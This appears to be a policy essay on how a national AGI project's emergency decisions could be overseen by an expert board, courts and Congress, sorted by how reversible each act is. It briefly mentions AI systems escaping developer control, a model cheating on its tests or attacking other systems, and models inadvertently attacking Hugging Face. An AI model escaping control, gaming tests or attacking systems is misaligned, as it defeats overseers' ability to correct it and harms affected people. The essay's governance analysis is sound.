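Congress could also have experts make the decision. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a civilian-led board whose decisions would bind the project, unlike Kennedy's 1963 procedure for hazardous experiments, which left the final decision to the president. The board would vote at four kinds of checkpoint:

- before pretraining;
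- after pretraining, before further training;
- before the project uses the model internally;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, technical staff would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. The US nuclear regulator similarly requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Passing a checkpoint would take a supermajority. On a five-member board, a two-thirds rule would mean four votes, so two unconvinced members could block the project.

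Stopping would be much easier. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, then justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within about an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. This suits irreversible decisions because the time lost to a mistaken halt is usually a much smaller harm than a mistaken start could cause. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that staff could abuse the power to sabotage the project, but requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage.

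The proposal sets no deadline for the board. METR took 77 days to assess Anthropic's research, so a board that first saw a model during an emergency would be too slow. Hastings-Woodhouse would give board members the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. They could then follow the model from the start of training and would only need to assess the latest request.

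If the board had to follow ordinary regulatory procedures, it could lose most of a year. Mark and Scher calculate that a new rule can need up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. The board would also need separate clearance to collect the same information from ten or more people, which they say can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. Congress can exempt the board from these requirements. Many would not apply to a government project anyway, because the law already exempts rules about military functions, agency management and public property from public comment.

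A president might still appoint compliant members or dismiss difficult ones. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites, whose five members need Senate confirmation and include no more than three from one party. But the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so fixed terms may offer little protection. Congress could rule that only confirmed members count towards a vote, and that the project may not proceed if too few remain. A president who dismissed the members would then have nobody to approve the next step.

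The board might also find that no honest safety case is possible. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks researchers do not yet know how to write a full one for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and accepts that following the rules could delay AGI. The delay would be a real drawback, but the alternative is to go ahead without knowing whether the next step is safe.

Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety questions, such as whether a model is likely to escape its controls. Elected members should decide whether the public should have a copy of the weights to limit the government's power, because that is a political question.

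### Asking a judge

Judges already decide urgent and secret applications for surveillance, so a court could examine an AI decision within a day or two. The most prominent recent proposal to involve courts puts the burden on the side that wants to stop a model. Anthropic circulated a draft bill among members of Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that all of these conditions held:

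- the risk was foreseeable and imminent;
- it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a bill under which a court order could halt a model for 45 days. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. No other agency could suspend a model.

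*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes the draft mainly because it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. A judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

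Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic had argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that government should be able to block or deter deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, while avoiding heavy-handed powers.

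The June shutdown explains some of the draft's caution, because requiring officials to prove their case protects a company from arbitrary treatment. A late ruling could still limit the harm from a hosted model, but it would be nearly useless against an open-weight release. An evaluator could discover the danger on the first day and report it on the third, within the legal deadline, but by then people all over the world would have the weights. "Imminent" is also the wrong test for publication, because a release can become impossible to reverse long before anyone uses it to cause harm.

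A national AGI project has no comparable claim to protection from the government, since it is part of the government. Congress could reverse the burden and make officials persuade a judge before they act. The judge would decide factual questions set by the statute, such as whether an attack was happening and whether officials could switch off the proposed response. Congress could not ask the judge whether publication was good policy, because federal courts decide legal disputes. The hearing might be one-sided, since only the project's officials would know the facts. The court would therefore need a lawyer with security clearance to argue against them.

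### Refusing permission altogether

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, goes much further than the other proposals. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A national AGI project would aim to build almost exactly that. If a law with this definition covered the government, it would end the project, and no official could apply for an exception.

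For less capable systems, the bill would pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would then need approval from a federal agency before deployment, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

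A ban is the simplest rule to obey, and nobody has to make a hurried decision under it. It's also slow to undo, because a government that later wanted AGI would need both a new law and a project the ban had kept it from building. Whether that delay is a fault depends on how dangerous AGI would be. Someone who thinks nobody can yet build AGI safely will see the delay as the main benefit.

### How much speed is worth

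Fast procedures leave less time to find mistakes. The table uses the earlier example of an irreversible act, in which acting without review has an expected loss of 30. The review times and the share of bad acts each procedure stops are invented for illustration. The last three columns show the harm each procedure prevents minus the loss from delay, for three possible daily losses.

| Procedure | Bad acts stopped | Delay costs 0.1 a day | Delay costs 1 a day | Delay costs 10 a day |
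|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote after 50 days | 90% | 22 | −23 | −473 |
| Vote after 15 days | 90% | 25.5 | 12 | −123 |
| Board, 5 days | 80% | 23.5 | 19 | −26 |
| Judge, 1 day | 50% | 14.9 | 14 | 5 |
| Advance conditions, checked in 6 hours | 50% | 15 | 14.8 | 12.5 |

As delay becomes more harmful, the best choice shifts from the 15-day vote to the board and then to the advance conditions. The calculation leaves out good acts that reviewers wrongly refuse, and including them would reduce every figure. It also treats the procedures as alternatives, although a statute could combine them. For instance, Congress could authorise a few emergency uses in advance, leave the training checkpoints to the board and decide on publication itself.

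### Rivals and surprise attacks

Officials in an AGI project would probably object first that a rival might gain a permanent lead during the review. If American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei estimates, a 10-day review would use up about 3% to 6% of that lead, and six reviews would use up between a sixth and a third. A review held during the waiting period Amodei wants before a new model starts improving its successors would add no delay.

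The estimate of the rival's progress may also be wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. To avoid this, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a separate group track foreign AI efforts, so that the people building the model could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

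Competition with rivals is a good reason to set a short deadline for approval, but it is a weak reason for an emergency exception, because a national AGI project would always have rivals and could always claim the exception. It would justify abandoning prior approval altogether only if a few days could permanently decide the race and officials could not have asked earlier. That is unlikely for a training run, which takes months to prepare.

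The possibility of an attack that leaves only hours to respond is a much better reason for an exception. Suppose malware is shutting down hospitals and a model inside the project could help stop it. If officials could later undo most of any harm from using the model, waiting for approval would probably do more harm than acting first.

Like the emergency release in annawang's proposal, the exception could cover one incident and one named model that has already passed its security tests. Officials would run the model on machines the project controls, record everything it does and tell the board immediately. The permission would end after 72 hours unless the board extended it. Officials could not use the exception to publish weights or let the model start improving its successor. The 48-hour exception in Gillibrand's bill lacks most of these limits. The Defense Secretary alone decides that it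 applies, and the deployment has no end date.

Attacks can also require fast communication. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence warnings that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could alert the board and congressional leaders at the same time. Drills would show whether enough board members could meet and vote within the time allowed.

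Prior approval might be too slow in an attack that nobody foresaw. The only effective response might be irreversible, and waiting even a day might do more harm than the response itself. Writing an exception for such a case would be dangerous, because officials could claim it whenever they were sure they were right. It may be better to keep the act illegal and let an official who is convinced it is necessary break the law openly and ask Congress for forgiveness, as Lincoln did. Congress might forgive too easily, but the risk of punishment would discourage weak claims.

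### Leaks, deadlock and competence

If Congress had to approve the project's decisions, more people would learn its secrets. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with security-cleared staff and secure computers for examining classified systems. Its staff could work with the model inside the project, to avoid creating another site where thieves could steal the weights. Gillibrand's classified annex would let members vote in public on a request whose details stay secret.

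Some secrets would lose their value if Congress debated them at all, such as a plan to use a model against an attacker who does not know the project has detected the attack. Advance authorisation helps because members can debate the type of operation without revealing a particular one. Secrecy is a much weaker argument against asking Congress before publishing a model's weights, since publication would make the model available to everyone anyway.

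Deadlock is a more serious problem. Senate votes on the Iran war were decided by one to three votes, and a similarly divided Congress might fail to approve something the country needed. If failure to vote counts as refusal, a minority that can delay a vote can block the act. The fast procedure in Gillibrand's bill reduces this risk but does not remove it. But officials can usually correct a mistaken refusal by asking again the next week, while a mistaken publication can't be undone. Deadlock therefore does the least damage when the proposed act is permanent and the opportunity to take it will still be there later.

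O'Keefe admits that giving complex technical decisions to an unpopular and gridlocked Congress may seem unwise, but argues that unchecked automation of the executive would be worse. O'Keefe also notes that Congress has made detailed decisions before, such as setting the exact number of troops and their daily rations in its early years. The new office would have separate staff for the majority and minority parties, as congressional committees do, so that each party has experts it trusts. It would also have some shared nonpartisan staff.

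This reply is only partly convincing. Rations are easier to understand than an AI model, and O'Keefe doubts that more staff alone would wake Congress from its "current slumber". Technical experts also have gaps in their knowledge; Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. But a president also depends on advisers to understand these systems, so Congress's lack of expertise is a reason to give it better advice, not to let the president decide alone.

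### A president who refuses to ask

A president might claim that the Constitution allows the act regardless of what Congress has said. That claim is strongest during an attack, so an exception for defensive uses that can be stopped would remove much of the likely conflict.

The president might still ignore a valid law. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if determined enough. Such defiance does more damage when the act is irreversible, because a court would probably rule too late. Physical controls therefore matter more for an AGI project than for most government programmes. Congress could require the project to keep its weights on machines that release a copy only when the project director and a board official each enter their own digital key. A president could order the official to hand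 over the key, or engineers to bypass the lock, but either way would need their help to break the law.

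## Sorting the emergency decisions of a national AGI project

A two-key lock is useful only if the project's statute lists the acts that need the second key. The table applies the reversibility test to decisions officials might want to make in an emergency. The times are estimates based on judgment, and a very capable model would shorten several of them. "Board" means an expert board with the legal power to refuse.

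| Decision | What officials can undo | How soon they lose that | Cost of waiting | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted release to approved users | Nearly everything | Months | Small, unless the users are under attack | Notify-then-ratify |
| Hosted release to the public | Future access, but not past answers or copied abilities | Days to weeks | Usually small | Board approval, then growth in stages |
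| Use inside the project, with power to change systems | Access, but perhaps not the changes | At the first serious change | Large during an attack | Board approval, with a 72-hour emergency exception |
| Replacing government staff | Most of it, while the old staff can return | Months | Small | Notify-then-ratify, with no dismissals before the vote |
| Publishing weights | Almost nothing | At the first download | Small | Vote of Congress |
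| Giving weights to an ally | Nothing the project can check | On delivery | Small if hosted access would do | Vote of Congress |
| Training a stronger model without using it | Everything except the method | As staff learn the method | Weeks of lead | Board approval and notice to Congress |
| Handing research to a stronger model | Less with each generation | Weeks, or days in a fast run | Days of lead | Vote of Congress for the first run, then the board |
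| Pausing a run | The pause, but not the lost time | Depends on the rival | Possibly very large | Pause at once, board vote within a week |
| Taking over private computers | Most of it | Weeks | Large during an attack | Notify-then-ratify, under an earlier statute |
| Taking over a laboratory | Ownership, but not secrets or lost staff | Days | Usually small | Vote of Congress |
| Deleting a model | Nothing, once every copy is gone | At once | Small if staff can lock the model away | Board approval |
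| Warning of a dangerous discovery | Very little | At once | Grows every day | Quick expert check, then act and report |
| Publishing the method behind it | Nothing | At once | Small once defenders have the warning | Board approval |
| Sabotaging a rival's project | Access to its machines, but not damage or retaliation | At the first damage | Seldom a matter of hours | Vote of Congress on a classified request |

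Irreversibility alone does not determine how an emergency decision should be made. Officials cannot take back a public warning, for example, but they should still issue it quickly because people stay exposed to the danger until they hear it.

### Pausing a run

Engineers can usually stop a training run and later continue from the last checkpoint. At $2 an hour for each chip, leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day, which a national programme could afford.

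A project cannot recover the time it loses to a pause. If a rival is 30 days behind and keeps working, a 14-day pause uses up nearly half the lead and a 30-day pause uses up all of it. A pause is therefore only partly reversible. Being overtaken is not always permanent, however, and officials who say it would be should have to explain why the project could not catch up.

A withdrawal clock would be dangerous for pauses. Suppose staff stopped a run because they feared losing control of it, and Congress then failed to vote. Under notify-then-ratify, the pause would lapse on day 60 and the run would restart, although nobody had shown it was safe. A better rule would let staff pause at once and require the board to vote within a week. If the board failed to vote, the run would stay paused and the board would have to explain itself to Congress. A timid board could stall the project this way, but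 Congress could replace its members or authorise the run itself.

### Deleting a model

Deleting a model is one of the most final acts, even though it looks like the most cautious. Staff could train a replacement from the same data and code, but that could take months, and the new model would be similar rather than identical. If the deleted model had attacked other systems or cheated on its tests, investigators would lose their best evidence of why. Deletion can also protect officials by destroying evidence, as Poindexter did when he tore up the Iran finding.

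The usual reason for haste is fear of theft, and staff can remove most of that risk by putting the model in storage. They would copy the weights to drives with no network connection, encrypt them with two keys held by different people, and wipe every other copy. Suppose the risk of theft is 2% a month for a model in use and 0.1% a month for one in storage. The risk during a ten-day wait for the board would then be about 0.7% if the model stayed in use and 0.03% if it were in storage.

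A legislature might want to destroy a model permanently so that no later government could use it against its citizens. That is a legitimate reason, but it is a political judgment that needs a vote, and legislators should know that they may never be able to confirm that every copy is gone. The statute could also let staff wipe a site that an enemy was about to capture, provided a stored copy existed elsewhere.

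### Taking over computers and laboratories

In an emergency, the project might try to take over private companies' computers, or a whole laboratory. The leading American precedent is a failed seizure. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a planned strike. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, and Congress took no action. Truman in effect used notify-then-ratify without a statute providing for it.

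The Court ruled against him on 2 June by six votes to three. Congress had rejected an emergency seizure power in 1947. Two other statutes did let the president take property, but only under conditions that the government admitted it had not met. The ruling came on day 55 of the seizure. If the War Powers clock had applied, the seizure would have ended five days later without congressional approval.

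Truman's order to seize the steel mills was fairly easy to reverse because the mills kept working as before, with the companies' own presidents managing them for the government. The government can likewise return a seized data centre and pay for its use, but customers who lost access in the meantime, especially hospitals, may have suffered permanent harm.

A laboratory is different because most of its value lies in secrets and people. Once officials have copied the weights and read the research, handing back the building does not restore the company's position, and researchers who resigned may not return.

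The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that a president can already take partial control of AI companies. The president would order government-paid, nonvoting directors onto their boards, with access to every internal document on AI development. The directors would report on risks, and the president would pass their reports to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless renewed. The article distinguishes the steel case because steel did not threaten the existence of the state, and it describes the plan as collecting intelligence, not taking property.

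The expiry date and the reports make this much easier to undo than a seizure. But the legal argument is weak. The Court ruled against Truman because he had no authority from Congress or the Constitution, and a product's danger would not give a president that authority. The article also argues that the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require any product with a military use. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, leaving mainly a power to put government orders ahead of other customers'.

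An emergency may require only that government orders come first. If it requires seizing computers, Congress could decide beforehand which ones officials may take, for how long and at what price, and exempt hospitals and other essential services. A withdrawal clock would then work well for the seizure.

### Publishing a dangerous discovery

An AGI project might discover something dangerous, such as a way to break a common form of encryption. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026).

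*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the private discussions had begun in the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was alarmed, and the administration asked for a pause in the research. One fear was that China would steal the work. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, dates the pause to October at Anthropic and November at Google.

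On 2 December, the NSA publicly warned operators of national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The UK's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

Even this limited disclosure had irreversible effects. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently mixed messages in which cryptocurrencies plunged, cybersecurity shares soared and even experts struggled to judge the danger. An official assured people that they did not need to hoard food. Investors who had sold in a panic did not get their money back when the companies explained themselves on Saturday.

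Publishing the method would go much further, because it would give attackers instructions while most systems were still vulnerable. Anthropic had less reason to hold back in July, when it described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic noted at the time that neither attack affected systems in use.

Failing to warn users also does permanent harm, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. If a weakness lets them do this, every day before users switch encryption methods adds to what spies will eventually be able to read. An early warning would have let users start switching sooner, though the NSA may have needed part of the autumn to check the findings and prepare its advice.

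A government also cannot count on keeping a method secret. Goldwasser opposes slowing the research because others may make the same discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Two companies found the weaknesses independently, which supports her argument. If five other laboratories each had a 2% chance of finding the same flaw in any month, the chance that at least one would find it within six months would be about 45%.

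A project should therefore decide separately whether to issue the warning and when to publish the method. Officials could issue the warning as soon as a few outside experts had confirmed the flaw, then report to Congress. The board would decide when to publish the method, and would have to reconsider every 90 days so that secrecy did not continue by default.

The NSA should not decide alone, because it spies on foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, and so can benefit from a flaw that stays secret. VandeHei compares its scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The Jerusalem Post reports that the agency is considering a rule that would give it the first look at significant code-breaking results. Giving the NSA early access makes sense, but it doesn't justify excluding Congress.

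### Sabotaging a rival's project

Officials who feared a rival's progress might want to use AI to corrupt the rival's training data, wreck its chips or cut off its electricity. They could remove their software from the rival's machines afterwards, but that would not undo the damage or the rival's reasons to retaliate. The attack could also spread beyond its target. OpenAI has reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' inadvertent attack on Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A system built to attack would have more opportunity to go wrong than those models had.

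The War Powers Resolution would help little. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that an AI attack might fall outside even a reformed law. A 2014 bill to replace the Resolution covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI system could complete an attack within hours, without involving any members of the armed forces.

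The rules on covert action also have gaps. Patell and Guest note that a president who has told only the eight congressional leaders can keep the full intelligence committees uninformed beyond 180 days by declaring that extraordinary circumstances continue. Since 2018, US law has treated secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which generally exempts them from the covert-action rules.

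Requiring a vote before sabotage might also make the country safer. Patell and Guest argue that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from acquiring AI powerful enough to threaten the rival's survival. If the president needed Congress's consent to strike first, the rival would have somewhat more reason to believe that the United States would hold back. They accept that this would do little to reassure a government already certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but a rival that is unsure may need less reassurance.

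The main objection to requiring a legislative vote before an attack is that the vote could warn the target. Even with a closed session and a classified annex, several hundred people would know, and some attacks would become impractical. That is acceptable when the United States would be striking first, because the attack could start a war. Blocking hostile traffic or disconnecting American machines needs no such vote, because engineers can reverse both.

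### A rival three weeks away

Suppose that on day 0, intelligence officers report that a rival will start a self-improving run in three weeks. The project has just trained a model that could also do such a run, and the project's director asks to start first. Engineers could begin that day if they skipped the security tests and the shutdown drill, which together take ten days.

The comparison assumes that once a run begins, capability doubles and the recoverable share halves every 30 days. It also assumes that under either form of prior approval, Congress votes on day 10, the deadline suggested earlier for an AGI statute. The strict form forbids even preparation before the vote, while the split rule allows reversible preparation to start at once but delays the run until after the vote. The table shows the results if Congress approves, with the recoverable share in brackets.

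| Day | Notify-then-ratify | Strict prior approval | Split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run starts (100%) | The director sends the request (100%) | The director sends the request and preparation starts (100%) |
| 2 | Congress gets the report; capability is up 5% (95%) | Congress studies the request (100%) | Testers try to steal the weights (100%) |
| 14 | Capability is 1.4 times the starting level (72%) | Preparation is four days old (100%) | The run is four days old, at 1.1 times (91%) |
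| 60 | The deadline arrives, at 4 times (25%) | The run is 40 days old, at 2.5 times (40%) | The run is 50 days old, at 3.2 times (31%) |

On day 0, officials have only one report, which may come from a single source, and they cannot tell whether "three weeks" is a plan or a boast. By day 2, analysts may have checked whether the rival has enough chips and electricity. Under notify-then-ratify, the project's own run has already begun by then, so the check cannot inform the decision to start it.

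By day 14, a second source might report that the rival has postponed its run by months. The director would then have little reason to hurry, but under notify-then-ratify the project would have two weeks of results and a staff eager to continue. The rival might also have noticed the run and brought its own forward. Under the split rule, Congress could have made its consent depend on a new intelligence assessment each week, and the project would lose much less by stopping a run only four days old. Under strict prior approval, the project would only have to cancel its preparations.

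If the first report was right, the rival starts on day 21. If it begins at the same level and improves at the same speed as the project, it will reach 2.5 times its starting capability by day 60. The split rule would leave the project clearly ahead, at 3.2 times. Strict prior approval would leave the two about level, because the project would finish preparing on day 20, only one day before the rival starts. Any hitch would let the rival go first.

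If Congress refuses, the difference is larger. Under either form of prior approval, the run never starts. Under notify-then-ratify, only 25% of the harm can still be avoided on day 60. With the earlier figures of a 30% chance of refusal and 100 units of harm, the expected loss from starting first is 22.5 units.

Much of that loss comes from the long deadline. If Congress also voted on day 10 under notify-then-ratify, about 79% of the harm would still be avoidable and the expected loss would fall to 6.2. This fairer comparison makes starting before the vote look much less reckless, but the 6.2 leaves out the danger of skipping the security tests. The director also gains little by starting before the vote, because under the split rule the project still starts 11 days before the rival, which is what the director asked for.

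If the warning came three days ahead instead of three weeks, the split rule would let the rival start a week before the project. Whether that week mattered would depend on how fast the rival's run improved and how far ahead the project already was. The project could avoid most of this problem by finishing its tests and asking for conditional approval before any alarm.

Preparation also has to be easy to undo. Reserving chips, testing the locks and practising a shutdown all qualify, but letting the new model write its successor's code does not, because that is the run itself. Congress should cap spending on preparation, since ten days of expensive work would make members reluctant to refuse the run. The project would also need to keep the preparation quiet, because a rival might mistake it for the start of the run and hurry.

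### Ways around the categories

Officials who disliked how an act was sorted could try to describe it differently, for example by dividing it into smaller acts. If a project gave 1,000 people access to a model and doubled the number every week, it would have more than a million users after ten weeks, although no single week's increase looked like a public release. Sabotage can be divided in the same way, into a series of intrusions that each do minor damage. A statute should count related acts over a year together and classify the first one by the plan it belongs to.

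Officials might also call a deployment a test. The law could define a test by its conditions: named participants, a closed network, a fixed end date, and no use of the results in real operations. Opening a model to a million people to "test demand" would fail the first two conditions. An agency that used a model's output to choose a target or rewrite a live system would be deploying the model, even if only five people were involved. Officials might relabel other acts too, much as The New Republic's article calls government control over a company's research intelligence collection. The definitions should therefore depend on what the act does, not on who carries it out or what they call it.

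False emergencies are harder to prevent because real ones also begin with incomplete evidence. In the steel case, Justice Jackson suspected that the Constitution's framers feared that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". Truman could have used another law to order the steelworkers back for 80 days, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains, but Congress had passed that law over his veto. An official who claims an emergency should have to say which milder measures are available and why they would not work.

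Outside confirmation and the 72-hour limit would help, but renewing a 72-hour exception 20 times would extend it by 60 days. Each renewal should need new evidence and a board vote, and the third should also need approval from Congress. An inspector could review every emergency claim a year later and publish how many were real. Officials would still sometimes exaggerate, but a poor record would make their next claim less persuasive.

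### Who settles a disputed case

Neither the director nor the president should classify a disputed act, because a single person can be mistaken or under pressure. In the Iran war, the president decided for himself whether the hostilities had ended. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, sees a similar danger in the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons and in company heads who decide alone to release advanced models.

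The board should decide first, because most disputes will be about technical facts, such as whether engineers can withdraw a model's changes. It should answer within 24 hours, and any two of its five members should be able to move an act into a stricter category. If the project disagrees, it could ask a judge with security clearance to decide what the statute means, as officials do when they apply for surveillance orders. Congress could change the categories by law but would not have to settle each dispute.

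Until the board answers, officials should choose the option that is easiest to undo. They should store a model securely instead of deleting it, offer hosted access instead of sharing the weights, and pause a run if its safety is in doubt. But if a model is already defending hospitals against an attack, switching it off may cause permanent harm, so it should keep running while the board decides.
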